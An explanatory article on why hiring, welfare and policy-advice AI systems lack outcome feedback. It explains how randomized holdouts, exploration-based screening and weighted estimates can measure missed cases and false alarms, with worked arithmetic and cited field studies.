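# Creating outcome feedback for AI decisions in hiring, welfare and policy advice

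## What outcome feedback is and why hiring, welfare and policy lack it

Outcome feedback is evidence from later events about whether a decision was right. A lender gets it when a borrower repays or defaults. Organizations use it to correct their judgment, and they need it just as much when they hand part of that judgment to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Employers now use AI systems to sort job applications, benefit agencies use them to flag claims that may be wrong, and officials use them to summarize evidence and draft policy. Outcome feedback is scarce in these fields, and some of it never arrives.

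A spam filter, by contrast, gets outcome feedback from its users. If an advertisement reaches the inbox, the user marks it as spam, often within minutes. If a friend's letter lands in the junk folder, the user can move it back. The user can inspect both folders, and the filter's decision does not change whether a message is spam.

Suppose a program ranks 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs. After a year or so, the employer knows something about the 100 people it hired but nothing about the other 900, unless it looks for that information. Hiring is a slow-feedback domain, meaning a field in which the results of decisions arrive late, become known for only some cases, or are hard to trace back to the decision.

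The AI can make two kinds of error. A missed case is one it should have selected but did not, such as a good applicant it rejected or a wrong benefit claim it cleared. A false alarm is one it selected but should not have, such as a poor hire or a correct claim sent for investigation. Ordinary records usually reveal far more about false alarms than about missed cases.

### Four obstacles

The most obvious obstacle is delay. An employer needs months to judge a recruit, and a school reform's effect on earnings may take two decades to appear. Meanwhile, a model that screens 10,000 applications a month will have screened 120,000 before the first recruits finish a year in the job. By then the vendor may have replaced the model, and the evidence will be about a product no longer in use.

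Waiting does not help when the outcome stays hidden for everyone the system turned down. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the standard examples: a lender sees repayment or default only on loans it makes, and an employer sees job performance only in people it hires. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that courts have the same problem with bail. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can see whether that person would have turned up in court if released.

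Suppose 80 of the 100 recruits do well. The employer still can't tell how well the program chose, because its personnel files don't show how many of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well. Let *m* be that number. The program then found 80/(80 + *m*) of the good applicants. If *m* is 0, it found all of them. If *m* is 720, then 80% of all the applicants were good, and choosing at random would have worked equally well on average. If *m* is 900, the program found about 8% of the good applicants and did worse than random choice would have on average.

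An analyst can estimate *m* from recruits who resemble the rejected applicants on paper only if the paper record contains whatever drove the choice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the harder case, in which the person deciding, such as a judge, saw information that the data lack. The same problem arises when a recruiter overrules a low score after a good phone call. The low scorers who were hired had something in their favor that nobody wrote down, so their results will probably overstate how well low scorers as a whole would do.

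An employer can watch a recruit for years and still not learn what would have happened without the hire, which it needs to know to judge the decision fully. Let *Y*(1) be the outcome if an organization selects a person and *Y*(0) the outcome if it does not. The effect of the decision is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but the organization can only ever observe one of the two. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) rightly treats this as a separate problem from selective labels. For example, an agency may send an unemployed woman on a training course and record a success when she finds work after four months, though she might have found work in three months without the course.

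A decision can also bring about the result that seems to confirm it. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in their review *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If good service raises tips, his predictions will seem right even if he can't tell who tips well. An employer that gives its highest-scoring recruits the best mentors has the same problem. To test his judgment, the waiter would have to serve some of his supposed poor tippers well and some of his supposed good tippers badly, and risk losing income. Exploration means choosing some uncertain cases to learn from them, while accepting a worse expected result now. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people who understood the dilemma would necessarily choose to learn.

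The last obstacle is noise, the effect of everything else on the outcome. A capable recruit can fail because the firm loses its main client, and a poor jobs program can look successful because it coincides with a boom. Some decision theorists conclude that we should judge a decision by how it was made and ignore how it turned out. Einhorn and Hogarth saw merit in this but thought people cannot disregard outcomes in practice.

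Averaging over more cases reduces noise. If the true success rate among recruits is 80%, luck alone can easily move the observed rate by 16 percentage points either way in a group of 25, but usually by less than 2 points in a group of 2,500. A large employer can collect outcomes for 2,500 recruits, but a government that reforms its pension system has only one case. Averaging also reduces only the luck that differs from person to person, so a recession that affects every recruit in the same year still shifts the average.

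### Hiring

The true outcome of a hiring decision is how well the person hired does the job compared with how the rejected applicants would have done it. The first evidence of the new employee's performance comes at the end of probation, with fuller evidence after a year or two and evidence on promotion later still. Managers and payroll departments can record this evidence, although managers' ratings partly reflect whom they like.

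Only later employers and the tax authorities could record what happens to rejected applicants, and neither has a reason to tell the firm that turned the applicants down. Public profiles are a partial substitute. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, checked whether candidates reported a new job on LinkedIn five months later. This is easy to check, but a new job shows only that another employer hired the candidate.

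Published figures on how many employers use AI in hiring disagree widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that 90% of US employers screen applicants with AI. This figure seems to come from a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) describes a narrower finding from that survey. Among those with a recruitment management system, more than 90% used it to filter or rank applicants. The finding excludes firms without such software, and a filter can be a simple keyword rule.

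Newer surveys give much lower numbers. The US Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, and among very large firms in information, professional services and finance it reaches 50% to 60%. Hiring is only one business function, so the share of firms using AI for hiring can be no higher than these figures, at least for what firms recognize as AI.

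SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organizations used AI in their HR departments and 27% used it in recruiting. Among the largest organizations, 60% used it somewhere in HR. Earlier SHRM surveys, cited by Wang and colleagues, found 26% using AI for HR tasks in 2024 and 43% in 2025, so the lower 39% figure may reflect a change in the question or sample more than a decline in use. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) surveyed 1,725 people about hiring practice and found that 36% used AI for HR purposes weekly or daily and 26% never did.

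Probably only a minority of employers use AI to recruit, but that minority seems to include many of the biggest. Big employers get many applications, so applicants probably encounter these systems more often than the share of firms using them would suggest. Few of these employers seem to collect outcome feedback. Of SHRM's respondents, 56% said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

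### Welfare

A benefit claim is already correct or incorrect under the rules on the day somebody makes it, so delay matters less here than who checks it. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record of December 2025, describes a typical arrangement. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, and the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25. A model scores the requests for fraud risk. Staff review those it rates as high risk, without seeing the score, and decide whether to pay.

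The staff decision serves as the recorded outcome and comes quickly, but it exists only for requests that staff reviewed. A fraudulent request that no control picks out goes through automatically, and may never be discovered unless it falls into the random control group that the department also sends to staff.

A reviewer can be wrong too. An appeal may correct the mistake months later, but if the claimant gives up without appealing, nothing shows that a mistake was made. The effects of a refusal on someone's rent, debts or health appear years later, in the records of landlords, hospitals and other agencies.

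Official figures on AI use are less detailed for welfare than for hiring. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveys the governments of its members, which are mostly rich countries. Its *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 27 of 36 countries used AI in public services in 2025, compared with 22 of 33 two years earlier, but public services include far more than benefits. The OECD's *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (2025) lists client support, back-office automation and fraud detection as the common uses in social protection, and describes governments as proceeding cautiously.

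### Policy advice

The true outcome of policy advice is the policy's effect on what it was meant to change, compared with the option the government rejected. This might be the effect of a wage subsidy on employment two or three years later, or of early schooling on adult earnings. Statistical offices and evaluation units can record what happened under the adopted policy, but not what would have happened under the rejected option.

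Policy advice is also hard to trace. An official may ask an AI system for a summary, keep half of it and pass the draft to a minister who changes it again. Unless the ministry files the original advice with its date, nobody can later compare it with what happened.

In the same OECD survey, 13 of 36 countries reported using AI to support policymaking in 2025. The same number used generative AI to draft policy documents or help draft them, and 15 used it for reports or summaries that inform decisions. Germany and the United States did not take part. A country with one pilot project counts the same as a country whose whole civil service uses AI daily. Fewer countries check their AI systems than use them. Ten reported measuring the impact of AI in government in any way, and 11 audit systems after putting them into service.

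### One model, many organizations

The effect of an undetected error grows with the number of organizations that share it. Researchers call this sharing algorithmic monoculture, which *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) defines as many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms.

Suppose a good applicant applies to five employers, each with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, all five reject her with probability 0.3⁵, about 1 in 400. If all five use one model that gives the same answer each time, that probability is 30%. The expected number of wrongful rejections is 1.5 either way, but the shared model concentrates them on the same people.

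If each of *n* organizations makes an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. This variance shrinks toward zero as *n* grows if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but it hardly shrinks if the organizations share a model, because ρ is then close to 1. Buying from different vendors may help less than it seems, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that separate language models can err on the same cases and so screen out the same applicants.

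*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a fair objection. If a fixed number of firms share a ranking and each hires the best remaining candidate, the top candidates take the first jobs and the next firms move down the list. A candidate rejected by one firm can therefore still be hired by another. The number of people left without work is the same as it would be with varied algorithms, though the people are probably different. The argument has less force in welfare because it depends on a fixed number of places, and an agency can wrongly refuse any number of claims.

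Monoculture also removes a way to compare decisions, a problem the objection doesn't address. When employers choose in different ways, an applicant rejected by one firm may excel at another, which gives someone a chance to notice the first firm's mistake. Evaluators have a similar chance when governments follow different advice. A shared model removes much of this accidental evidence, so organizations have to create it deliberately.

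Four methods can supply part of this feedback. In a randomized holdout, staff decide or check a randomly chosen share of cases without regard to the AI's recommendation, so that some cases the AI would have passed over also produce outcomes. Long-term follow-up links decisions to records of what happened over the following years, sometimes using a surrogate index, which forecasts a late outcome from several early measurements. A correspondence audit sends an organization applications that are identical except for one feature, such as the name, and compares the responses. In a conditional prediction market, people bet on what will follow a stated decision and get their money back if nobody makes that decision. The market's prices provide a forecast for each option before anyone has to choose.

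## Randomized holdouts: design and arithmetic

A randomized holdout works because chance alone picks its cases, so on average they resemble the rest of their group, even in ways nobody recorded. Statistical adjustment of ordinary records can't guarantee that.

The lottery can cover people the AI would reject, cases it cleared, or only the cases near its cut-off, or it can decide whether the AI is used. This choice determines which errors the lottery can reveal.

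### Accepting some people the AI would reject

Suppose a program chose 100 recruits from 1,000 applicants, and 80 of the recruits did well. To estimate how many of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well, the employer draws 45 of them by lottery, hires them on the same terms as everyone else and waits a year. Each rejected applicant had a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn, so each person drawn represents 20. If 18 of the 45 do well, the employer can estimate that the program missed about 360 good applicants and found 80 of roughly 440, or 18%. Because only 45 people were drawn, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 230 to 490.

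Few employers would select people this way, but some lenders have. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses records of 1,967 customers to whom a German company, Kreditech, granted small loans without scoring them. These customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as the borrowers Kreditech's normal process accepted, so the scoring helped lower the default rate.

Such data also show how misleading the ordinary records are. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that tests its model only on borrowers it has already accepted. The test estimated a default rate of about 1.4% among the loans the model would approve, but the true rate was about 21%. The paper also compared this kind of test on real loans with results from a randomly approved sample. Testing on accepted borrowers alone typically misjudged a common accuracy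 score by about 0.12, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect model earns 1.

The same design exposes false alarms when the AI's job is to block things. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how the payments company Stripe evaluates its fraud model by letting through a few of the payments it would normally block. In his made-up example, the model flags 100,000 of a million payments to block, and Stripe lets 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so about a fifth of the model's flags are false alarms. At that rate, 80,000 of the 100,000 flagged payments are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds turn up among the payments the model allowed, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud.

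### Checking some cases the AI cleared

A benefit agency can investigate a random sample of the claims its AI cleared, as thoroughly as it investigates the flagged ones, to estimate how many wrong claims the AI missed. Investigating the flagged claims shows how many were false alarms, and combining the two results gives the share of all wrong claims that the AI catches. The random control group for British benefit advances works on this principle.

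Tax authorities have long used random selection. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines about 15,000 randomly drawn tax returns a year almost line by line, alongside narrower audits of returns that look risky. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. When the simulated agency audited only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, its estimates of underpayment across all taxpayers were substantially biased. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when only the patients whom doctors chose to test get a definitive diagnosis (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

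### Randomizing whether staff see the AI's advice

An organization that cares more about whether the AI improves its decisions than about the AI's own errors can show staff the recommendation in a random half of cases and withhold it in the other half. Staff still make every decision, so this design can be used where the law requires a human to decide. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), which had to rely on old records of résumé screening, describes random assignment of the screening method as the ideal comparison.

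In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring formula recommended either cash bail or release on a signature, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random subset of hearings. They show that the difference in error rates between the two groups of hearings can be measured despite the selective labels problem.

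Suppose each half contains 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number *G* would return to court if released. The lottery makes *G* the same in both halves, apart from luck. Without the advice, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 560 return and 140 don't. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 590 return and 130 don't, so wrong releases fall by 10. The judge wrongly imposes bail on *G* − 560 people without the advice and *G* − 590 with it, a fall of 30 whatever *G* is. In total, the advice prevents 40 errors per 1,000 hearings, although nobody learns the total number of errors in either half.

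In the real trial of 1,891 hearings, the judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendation 70% of the time when it was hidden and 76% when it was shown, but the error rate didn't measurably change. The trial could put only upper and lower limits on how the formula would have done alone. In 9% of the hearings without advice, for example, the formula recommended release and the judge imposed cash bail, so nobody saw whether the formula was right. Even so, the formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it.

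A child-protection trial covering 4,681 children in Colorado had a more encouraging result. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (not the recruitment study with a similar title), Grimon and Mills (2026) randomized whether social workers saw a risk score when deciding which reported families to investigate. Children whose social workers saw the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, while the share of families investigated didn't change. Randomization let them measure the effect on the children directly, without labeling each decision right or wrong.

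The unit of randomization affects how well the two groups stay separate. Grimon and Mills randomized households, so a family reported twice stayed in the same group. An earlier trial elsewhere randomized teams and days, so families who came back could end up in both groups. Staff can also carry what they learn from one group to the other. A judge who sees the advice in half of cases may start to apply its logic in the other half, which would shrink the measured difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that earlier analyses ignored how an experiment's design changes judges' responses. One remedy is to randomize whole offices or judges, though this requires more cases because decisions in the same office tend to share errors.

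### Randomizing only near the cut-off

Most organizations would balk at accepting someone with a very low score. They can instead set two thresholds, select everyone above the upper one, reject everyone below the lower one and hold the lottery in between. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) analyzes this arrangement, called a tie-breaker design. It shows whether the normal cut-off is in the right place by measuring how many good applicants fall just below it and how many bad ones fall just above it. It doesn't detect good applicants with very low scores.

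An analyst can also learn from a sharp cut-off by comparing people just above it with people just below, but this takes more data than a lottery. Owen and Varian assume that half of all cases are selected and that outcomes change linearly with the score. Under these assumptions, a tie-breaker that puts a share Δ of cases in the lottery is 1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²) times as efficient as a sharp cut-off. A full lottery (Δ = 1) is four times as efficient, so it needs a quarter as many cases for the same precision. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) also finds gains of up to fourfold in a more flexible model.

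The lottery gives some places to people with lower scores, so the organization loses some of the benefit of targeting. In Owen and Varian's model, the share it loses is Δ², where Δ is the share of cases in the lottery. A lottery among the middle third of cases therefore gives up a ninth of that benefit and makes the data 63% more informative. That looks worthwhile when results take so long that the organization can't adjust as it goes.

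*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a similar experiment by a South African lender in 2004. The lender's managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Loan officers sorted rejected applicants into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer then randomly selected some of the 787 marginal applicants for approval. Those with better credit scores had a 50% chance of selection, and those with worse scores had a 25% chance. Of the resulting borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the lender's ordinary new borrowers. Karlan and Zinman estimate that the lender still made about $32 on each marginal loan, so it had been turning away profitable customers.

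The officers, whose pay depended partly on repayment, followed only 53% of the messages to approve. The 172 people who got loans were therefore the ones the officers trusted most, and the 71.5% probably makes marginal applicants as a whole look better than they are. The fair comparison is between everyone the lottery picked and everyone it didn't, whether or not they got a loan. Owen and Varian recall a similar problem in a Scottish experiment on school milk, described in 1931, in which some schools spoiled the comparison by giving the milk to the children they thought needed it most.

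### Estimating the number of missed cases

Let *πᵢ* be the chance that the lottery picks case *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the check finds a missed case and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated number of missed cases is the sum, over the cases checked, of

*M̂* = Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*.

Each missed case enters the sum with probability *πᵢ* and then counts 1/*πᵢ* times, so on average it counts once. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Dividing *M̂* by the number of cleared cases estimates the missed-case rate among them.

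Suppose an AI reviews 100,000 benefit claims, flags 5,000 and clears 95,000. The agency checks 950 of the cleared claims at random and finds 3% of them wrong. Applying that rate to all 95,000 cleared claims gives an estimate of 2,850 wrong claims that the AI missed. The 95% range for a rate *p* measured on *n* cases is roughly *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it runs from 1.9% to 4.1%, or about 1,800 to 3,900 missed claims. If staff also find 2,000 wrong claims among the 5,000 flagged, the AI caught about 41% of all wrong claims, with a range from 34% to 53%.

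The weights matter most when claims have different chances of being checked. For example, the agency might check 500 of the 5,000 cleared claims that scored just below the cut-off and 450 of the other 90,000, and find 105 wrong claims in the first group and 9 in the second. The raw error rate is 12%, which would wrongly suggest 11,400 missed cases. Weighting gives 105 × 10 + 9 × 200 = 2,850. Checking mostly borderline claims caught four times as many errors as the even lottery, but it made the estimate of the total slightly less precise, with a range of about 1,700 to 4,000, because too few checks fell on the large group of low-scoring claims.

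Very small selection chances make the estimate unstable, because a single wrong claim with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection adds 1,000 to the estimate when it is drawn. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) therefore divides by the total of the weights actually drawn, which introduces a little bias but makes the result steadier. No weighting can correct for cases that had no chance of selection. Karlan and Zinman's lottery excluded 705 applicants whom officers had called hopeless, so it couldn't show whether the officers were right about them.

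### How many cases a holdout needs

An agency may want to know whether its AI misses more wrong claims in one region than in another. To tell an error rate *p*₁ from a rate *p*₂, it needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

checks in each group. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false signal when there is none.

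| Error rates to tell apart | Checks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 90 |
| 3% and 5% | 1,500 |
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 |
| 0.3% and 0.5% | 15,600 |

If both errors are one-tenth as common, the comparison needs about ten times as many checks, because most checks find no error. Finding no errors is evidence that the error rate is low, but after 950 checks with no errors, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or some 300 missed cases among 95,000 claims.

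Including enough people from a small group can require a much larger sample. If a minority makes up 4% of claimants, an even lottery must check 37,500 claims to include 1,500 of theirs. The agency can give that group a higher chance of selection and correct for it with weights, but it would then check 1,500 of the group's 3,800 cleared claims, a heavy burden on the people the comparison is meant to protect. The Colorado trial included only about 170 Black children, so Grimon and Mills urge caution about their results. Comparing groups only among accepted people is easier, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that this misses any disparity among those rejected.

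A trial also needs more people when staff don't always follow the lottery. If they follow it in only half of cases, the difference between the groups halves and the trial needs four times as many people. At the South African lender, 53% of the applicants the computer approved got loans, compared with 2% of the others, so the trial needed nearly four times as many people as it would have if staff had always followed the computer's decisions.

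### What a holdout costs

The cost of a holdout is the number of cases in it times the expected loss per case. For a loan, the expected loss is the chance of default times the money lost, minus the chance of repayment times the interest earned. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 random loans of $400, would earn $60 on each one repaid, and expects a quarter to default with nothing recovered. It should expect to lose 0.25 × $400 − 0.75 × $60 = $55 per loan, or $55,000 in all. The expected loss can also be negative, as it apparently was in South Africa, where the lender made money on the loans and learned that it had been too strict.

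For a benefit agency, the expected loss is mostly staff time. At $60 a check, 950 checks cost $57,000 and find 28 or 29 wrong claims, at about $2,000 each. If only 0.3% of cleared claims were wrong, finding each one would cost $20,000. A manager who judges the holdout by the errors it catches will want to cancel it, but its main purpose is to estimate the error rate among the other 94,050 claims. The $57,000 doesn't account for the time and worry of the roughly 920 people whose claims were correct.

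An organization can reduce the harm from a holdout by giving riskier cases a smaller chance of approval. Manapat described letting through many payments that score just above Stripe's blocking threshold and almost none with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Stripe records each payment's chance of being let through so that it can weight the results and estimate how a different threshold would have performed. Manapat suggested thinking of this as a monthly budget for deliberate fraud losses. A larger budget makes the estimates more precise.

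### Who judges the outcome

The person who checks a case should not know the AI's score. A checker who knows that the AI cleared a claim may check it less carefully. If such checkers find only two thirds of the errors, the 3% in the example becomes 2%, and the estimate drops from 2,850 missed cases to 1,900. The AI then looks more accurate than it is because the checkers trusted it. An agency can prevent this by removing the score from the file and mixing lottery cases with flagged ones in one queue. Similarly, a manager who knows that a recruit came in by lottery may give her lower ratings or duller work, and the duller work could actually make her perform worse.

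The people under study may also need to be unaware of the experiment. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method assumes that whether the judge sees a recommendation doesn't directly affect how defendants behave. Karlan and Zinman told neither the applicants nor the survey firm that interviewed them about the experiment.

Blinding does not help if the recorded outcome is a biased judgment. Suppose 3% of claims are wrong in each of two groups, but checkers also mark 2% of the second group's correct claims as wrong. The recorded error rates will be about 3% and 5%. With 1,500 checks in each group, the agency will probably find a difference that exists only in its checkers' judgment, and a larger sample will make it more confident in that finding. Checkers can also miss wrong claims. The IRS adjusts its estimates for underpayments that auditors fail to find. If benefit checks caught only 80% of wrong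 claims, the 2,850 missed cases would actually number about 3,560.

The child-protection score had this problem because it predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. If the agency had been too quick to remove children from poor families, a model that learned this pattern would look accurate when tested against removals. Grimon and Mills therefore measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the agency doesn't produce. Higher scores did go with more harm in those records. But doctors confirm maltreatment in far fewer children than suffer it, so Grimon and Mills combined six measures, including injuries and avoidable emergency visits, to catch more of it. The index still misses children whom nobody takes to a hospital.

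## Holdouts and exploration in hiring

Employers rarely run a true holdout, because it means hiring people they doubt. The US Army did something close to it during the Second World War. It chose cadets for pilot training with a written exam and then a set of aptitude tests, which it combined into a score from 1 to 9. From late 1943 to early 1944, it also admitted about 1,000 men whatever their scores. The Aviation Psychology Program, the Army research group that developed the tests, reports that these men trained at schools throughout the country, "mixed unrecognizably" with other cadets, so instructors had little chance to treat them differently.

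The scores predicted success well. Of the 442 men who scored 1 to 3, only 16 graduated as pilots (4%), compared with 113 of the 199 who scored 7 to 9 (57%). But the minimum score of 7 that the Army required by June 1945 would have excluded about 150 of the experimental group's graduates, more than half the total. The Army could accept this because it had more candidates than it could train.

Roughly 260 of the 1,000 men in the experiment graduated. If the Army had given all the places to men scoring 7 to 9, about 570 probably would have. The experiment also didn't lead to better tests. A psychologist studied 15 high scorers who had failed and 16 low scorers who had graduated, and attributed the difference to motivation and emotional maturity. But the Army's interview, which was supposed to detect those qualities, hadn't distinguished between the two groups.

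A medical school in Houston ran a similar test by accident. In 1979 the Texas legislature made it enlarge its entering class after it had chosen its students, so it admitted 50 applicants it had first rejected. *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* (DeVaul, Jervey and colleagues, 1987) found no meaningful difference in performance between these students and the others through medical school and the first year of further training. The school had interviewed both groups, so the result casts doubt on how it ranked its interviewees, but doesn't show that anyone who applied would have done as well.

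For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and posted public evaluations of their work. Other employers then hired these workers more often than similar workers she hadn't picked. Pallais paid for the information, but the workers and their later employers got much of the benefit. This gives a single firm a reason to explore less than would be good for the market as a whole.

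### Ranking applicants by estimate plus uncertainty

Exploration costs less if an employer interviews doubtful applicants instead of hiring them, and concentrates on those it knows least about. Li, Raymond and Bergman studied this approach in *Hiring as Exploration* (final version 2025), using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and 90% of the interviews still didn't lead to a hire.

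An ordinary screening model uses supervised learning to estimate from past cases how likely each applicant is to be hired if interviewed, then picks those with the highest estimates. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, so it ranks applicants by how good they could plausibly turn out to be.

Suppose a firm has interviewed 500 people with backgrounds like Anna's and hired 150 of them, or 30%. It has interviewed only 20 people like Ben and hired 5, or 25%. The ordinary model prefers Anna. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate, is about 0.02 for Anna and 0.097 for Ben. The exploring rule adds 1.96 standard errors to each estimate:

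Anna: 0.30 + 1.96 × 0.02 ≈ 0.34

Ben: 0.25 + 1.96 × 0.097 ≈ 0.44

The firm therefore interviews Ben under this rule. If it interviews 100 more people like him and again hires 25%, the estimate stays at 0.25 but its standard error falls to about 0.04. Ben's score drops to 0.33, and Anna moves ahead. If the firm instead hires 40 of those 100, the estimate for people like Ben rises to 0.375, and they rank ahead of Anna even without the bonus. With the ordinary model, the firm would probably not have interviewed enough people like Ben to learn that their hiring rate was higher.

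Real applicants differ in many ways at once, so Li and her co-authors calculate the bonus from the whole record. An applicant with characteristics *x* gets the score

*s*(*x*) = *p̂*(*x*) + 1.96 × √[(*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ*V*⁻¹(*x* − *x̄*)],

where *p̂*(*x*) is the estimated chance of being hired and *x̄* is the average applicant. The matrix *V* records how much the characteristics varied among the people already in the data. The bonus is larger for someone with an unusual background, especially if the data contain little variation of that kind, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

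In the comparison, both models were trained on applications from 2016 and 2017, then chose interviewees from people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. Each model chose as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who chose the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Ordinary model | 32% (estimated) | 4.2% | 41% |
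| Exploring model | 27% (estimated) | 24.3% | 38% |

At these rates, 100 hires would take 1,000 interviews with the recruiters' choices, about 310 with the ordinary model's and 370 with the exploring model's. The exploring model would need roughly 60 more interviews per 100 hires than the ordinary model, but this difference is uncertain because the two models' yields were too close to distinguish statistically over the period.

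Both models' inputs included applicants' race, ethnicity and gender. When these were removed from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the yield dropped only slightly. The bonus rewards any unusual background, so it doesn't guarantee places for a particular group. A version of the ordinary model that had to match the makeup of the applicant pool had a much lower yield, about 10%.

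### What replaying old applications can show

The models in *Hiring as Exploration* did not decide who was interviewed. When a model chose someone the recruiters had rejected, the authors inferred that person's chance of being hired from similar applicants who did get interviews. Such estimates can be wrong if recruiters responded to strengths missing from the data. This is less of a concern here because the recruiters never met applicants and saw little beyond standardized résumé information.

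The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. This made it possible to check whether recruiters could spot strengths that weren't in the data. If they could, the few people a strict recruiter chose should have done better in interviews than the many a lenient one chose, but they did not.

The random assignment also created a small accidental holdout. Some borderline applicants got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among them, those the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired than those it gave low scores. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the recruiters were missing good people the model would have found. But it covers only borderline applicants, not those whom even a lenient recruiter would have rejected.

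Replaying past data was less suited to showing whether exploration helps a firm learn. For example, if the exploring model chose 50 theater graduates and recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them, it could learn from just those 5. There was no sign that either model learned over the 16 months. In a simulation in which Black applicants steadily became stronger candidates, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the ordinary one. The argument that learning makes exploration worthwhile therefore rests on theory and simulation. No report was found of a firm using such a rule to hire.

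The main outcome was also whether an applicant was hired, which is the company's own decision. If interviewers undervalue good people from unfamiliar colleges, a model that predicts interviewers' decisions will learn to undervalue them too. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had job performance ratings. Among workers with ratings, both models' scores tended to rise with performance, while recruiters, if anything, preferred those with lower ratings. These workers are too few and too unrepresentative for this result to be conclusive.

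An exploring rule can't replace a randomized holdout, because someone with a low estimate and a small exploration bonus has no chance of an interview. An employer that wants to know how many good applicants the rule misses also has to interview some rejected applicants chosen at random.

### A coin flip over the machine's choices

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment with real job applicants. A large company had trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would get an offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 applications and flagged about 800 with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. Half of these applicants, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went through the usual human review.

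Cowgill divides the extra job offers in the automatic half by the extra interviews, because the human screeners would have chosen many of the same people and comparing the two halves directly would understate the difference the algorithm made. About 200 of the 400 people in the ordinary half got interviews, compared with about 320 in the automatic half. The extra 120 were people the algorithm chose and the humans would have rejected. If the automatic half produced 44 more job offers, then 44/120, or 37%, of these people got offers. Cowgill found this 37% rate, which was higher than the rate for applicants whom both the humans and the algorithm chose.

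The candidates humans would have missed were also more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they added and deleted more lines of code per day, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The company didn't reward staff for either, and colleagues reviewed each change, so the measure was harder to game than it might sound, though still crude. Interviewers didn't know about the experiment. The 2020 draft is unfinished and leaves some comparison figures blank, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.

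This design revealed some good applicants whom the humans had rejected. It also revealed false alarms among the algorithm's choices, since most of the extra interviewees failed. It revealed very little about the good applicants the algorithm missed, because the coin flip never applied to the 39,200 or so it didn't flag, and the humans interviewed only those they liked. If just 1% of those 39,200 could have passed, the algorithm missed nearly 400 good applicants. Even at a pass rate of 37%, the 800 it flagged would have included only about 300.

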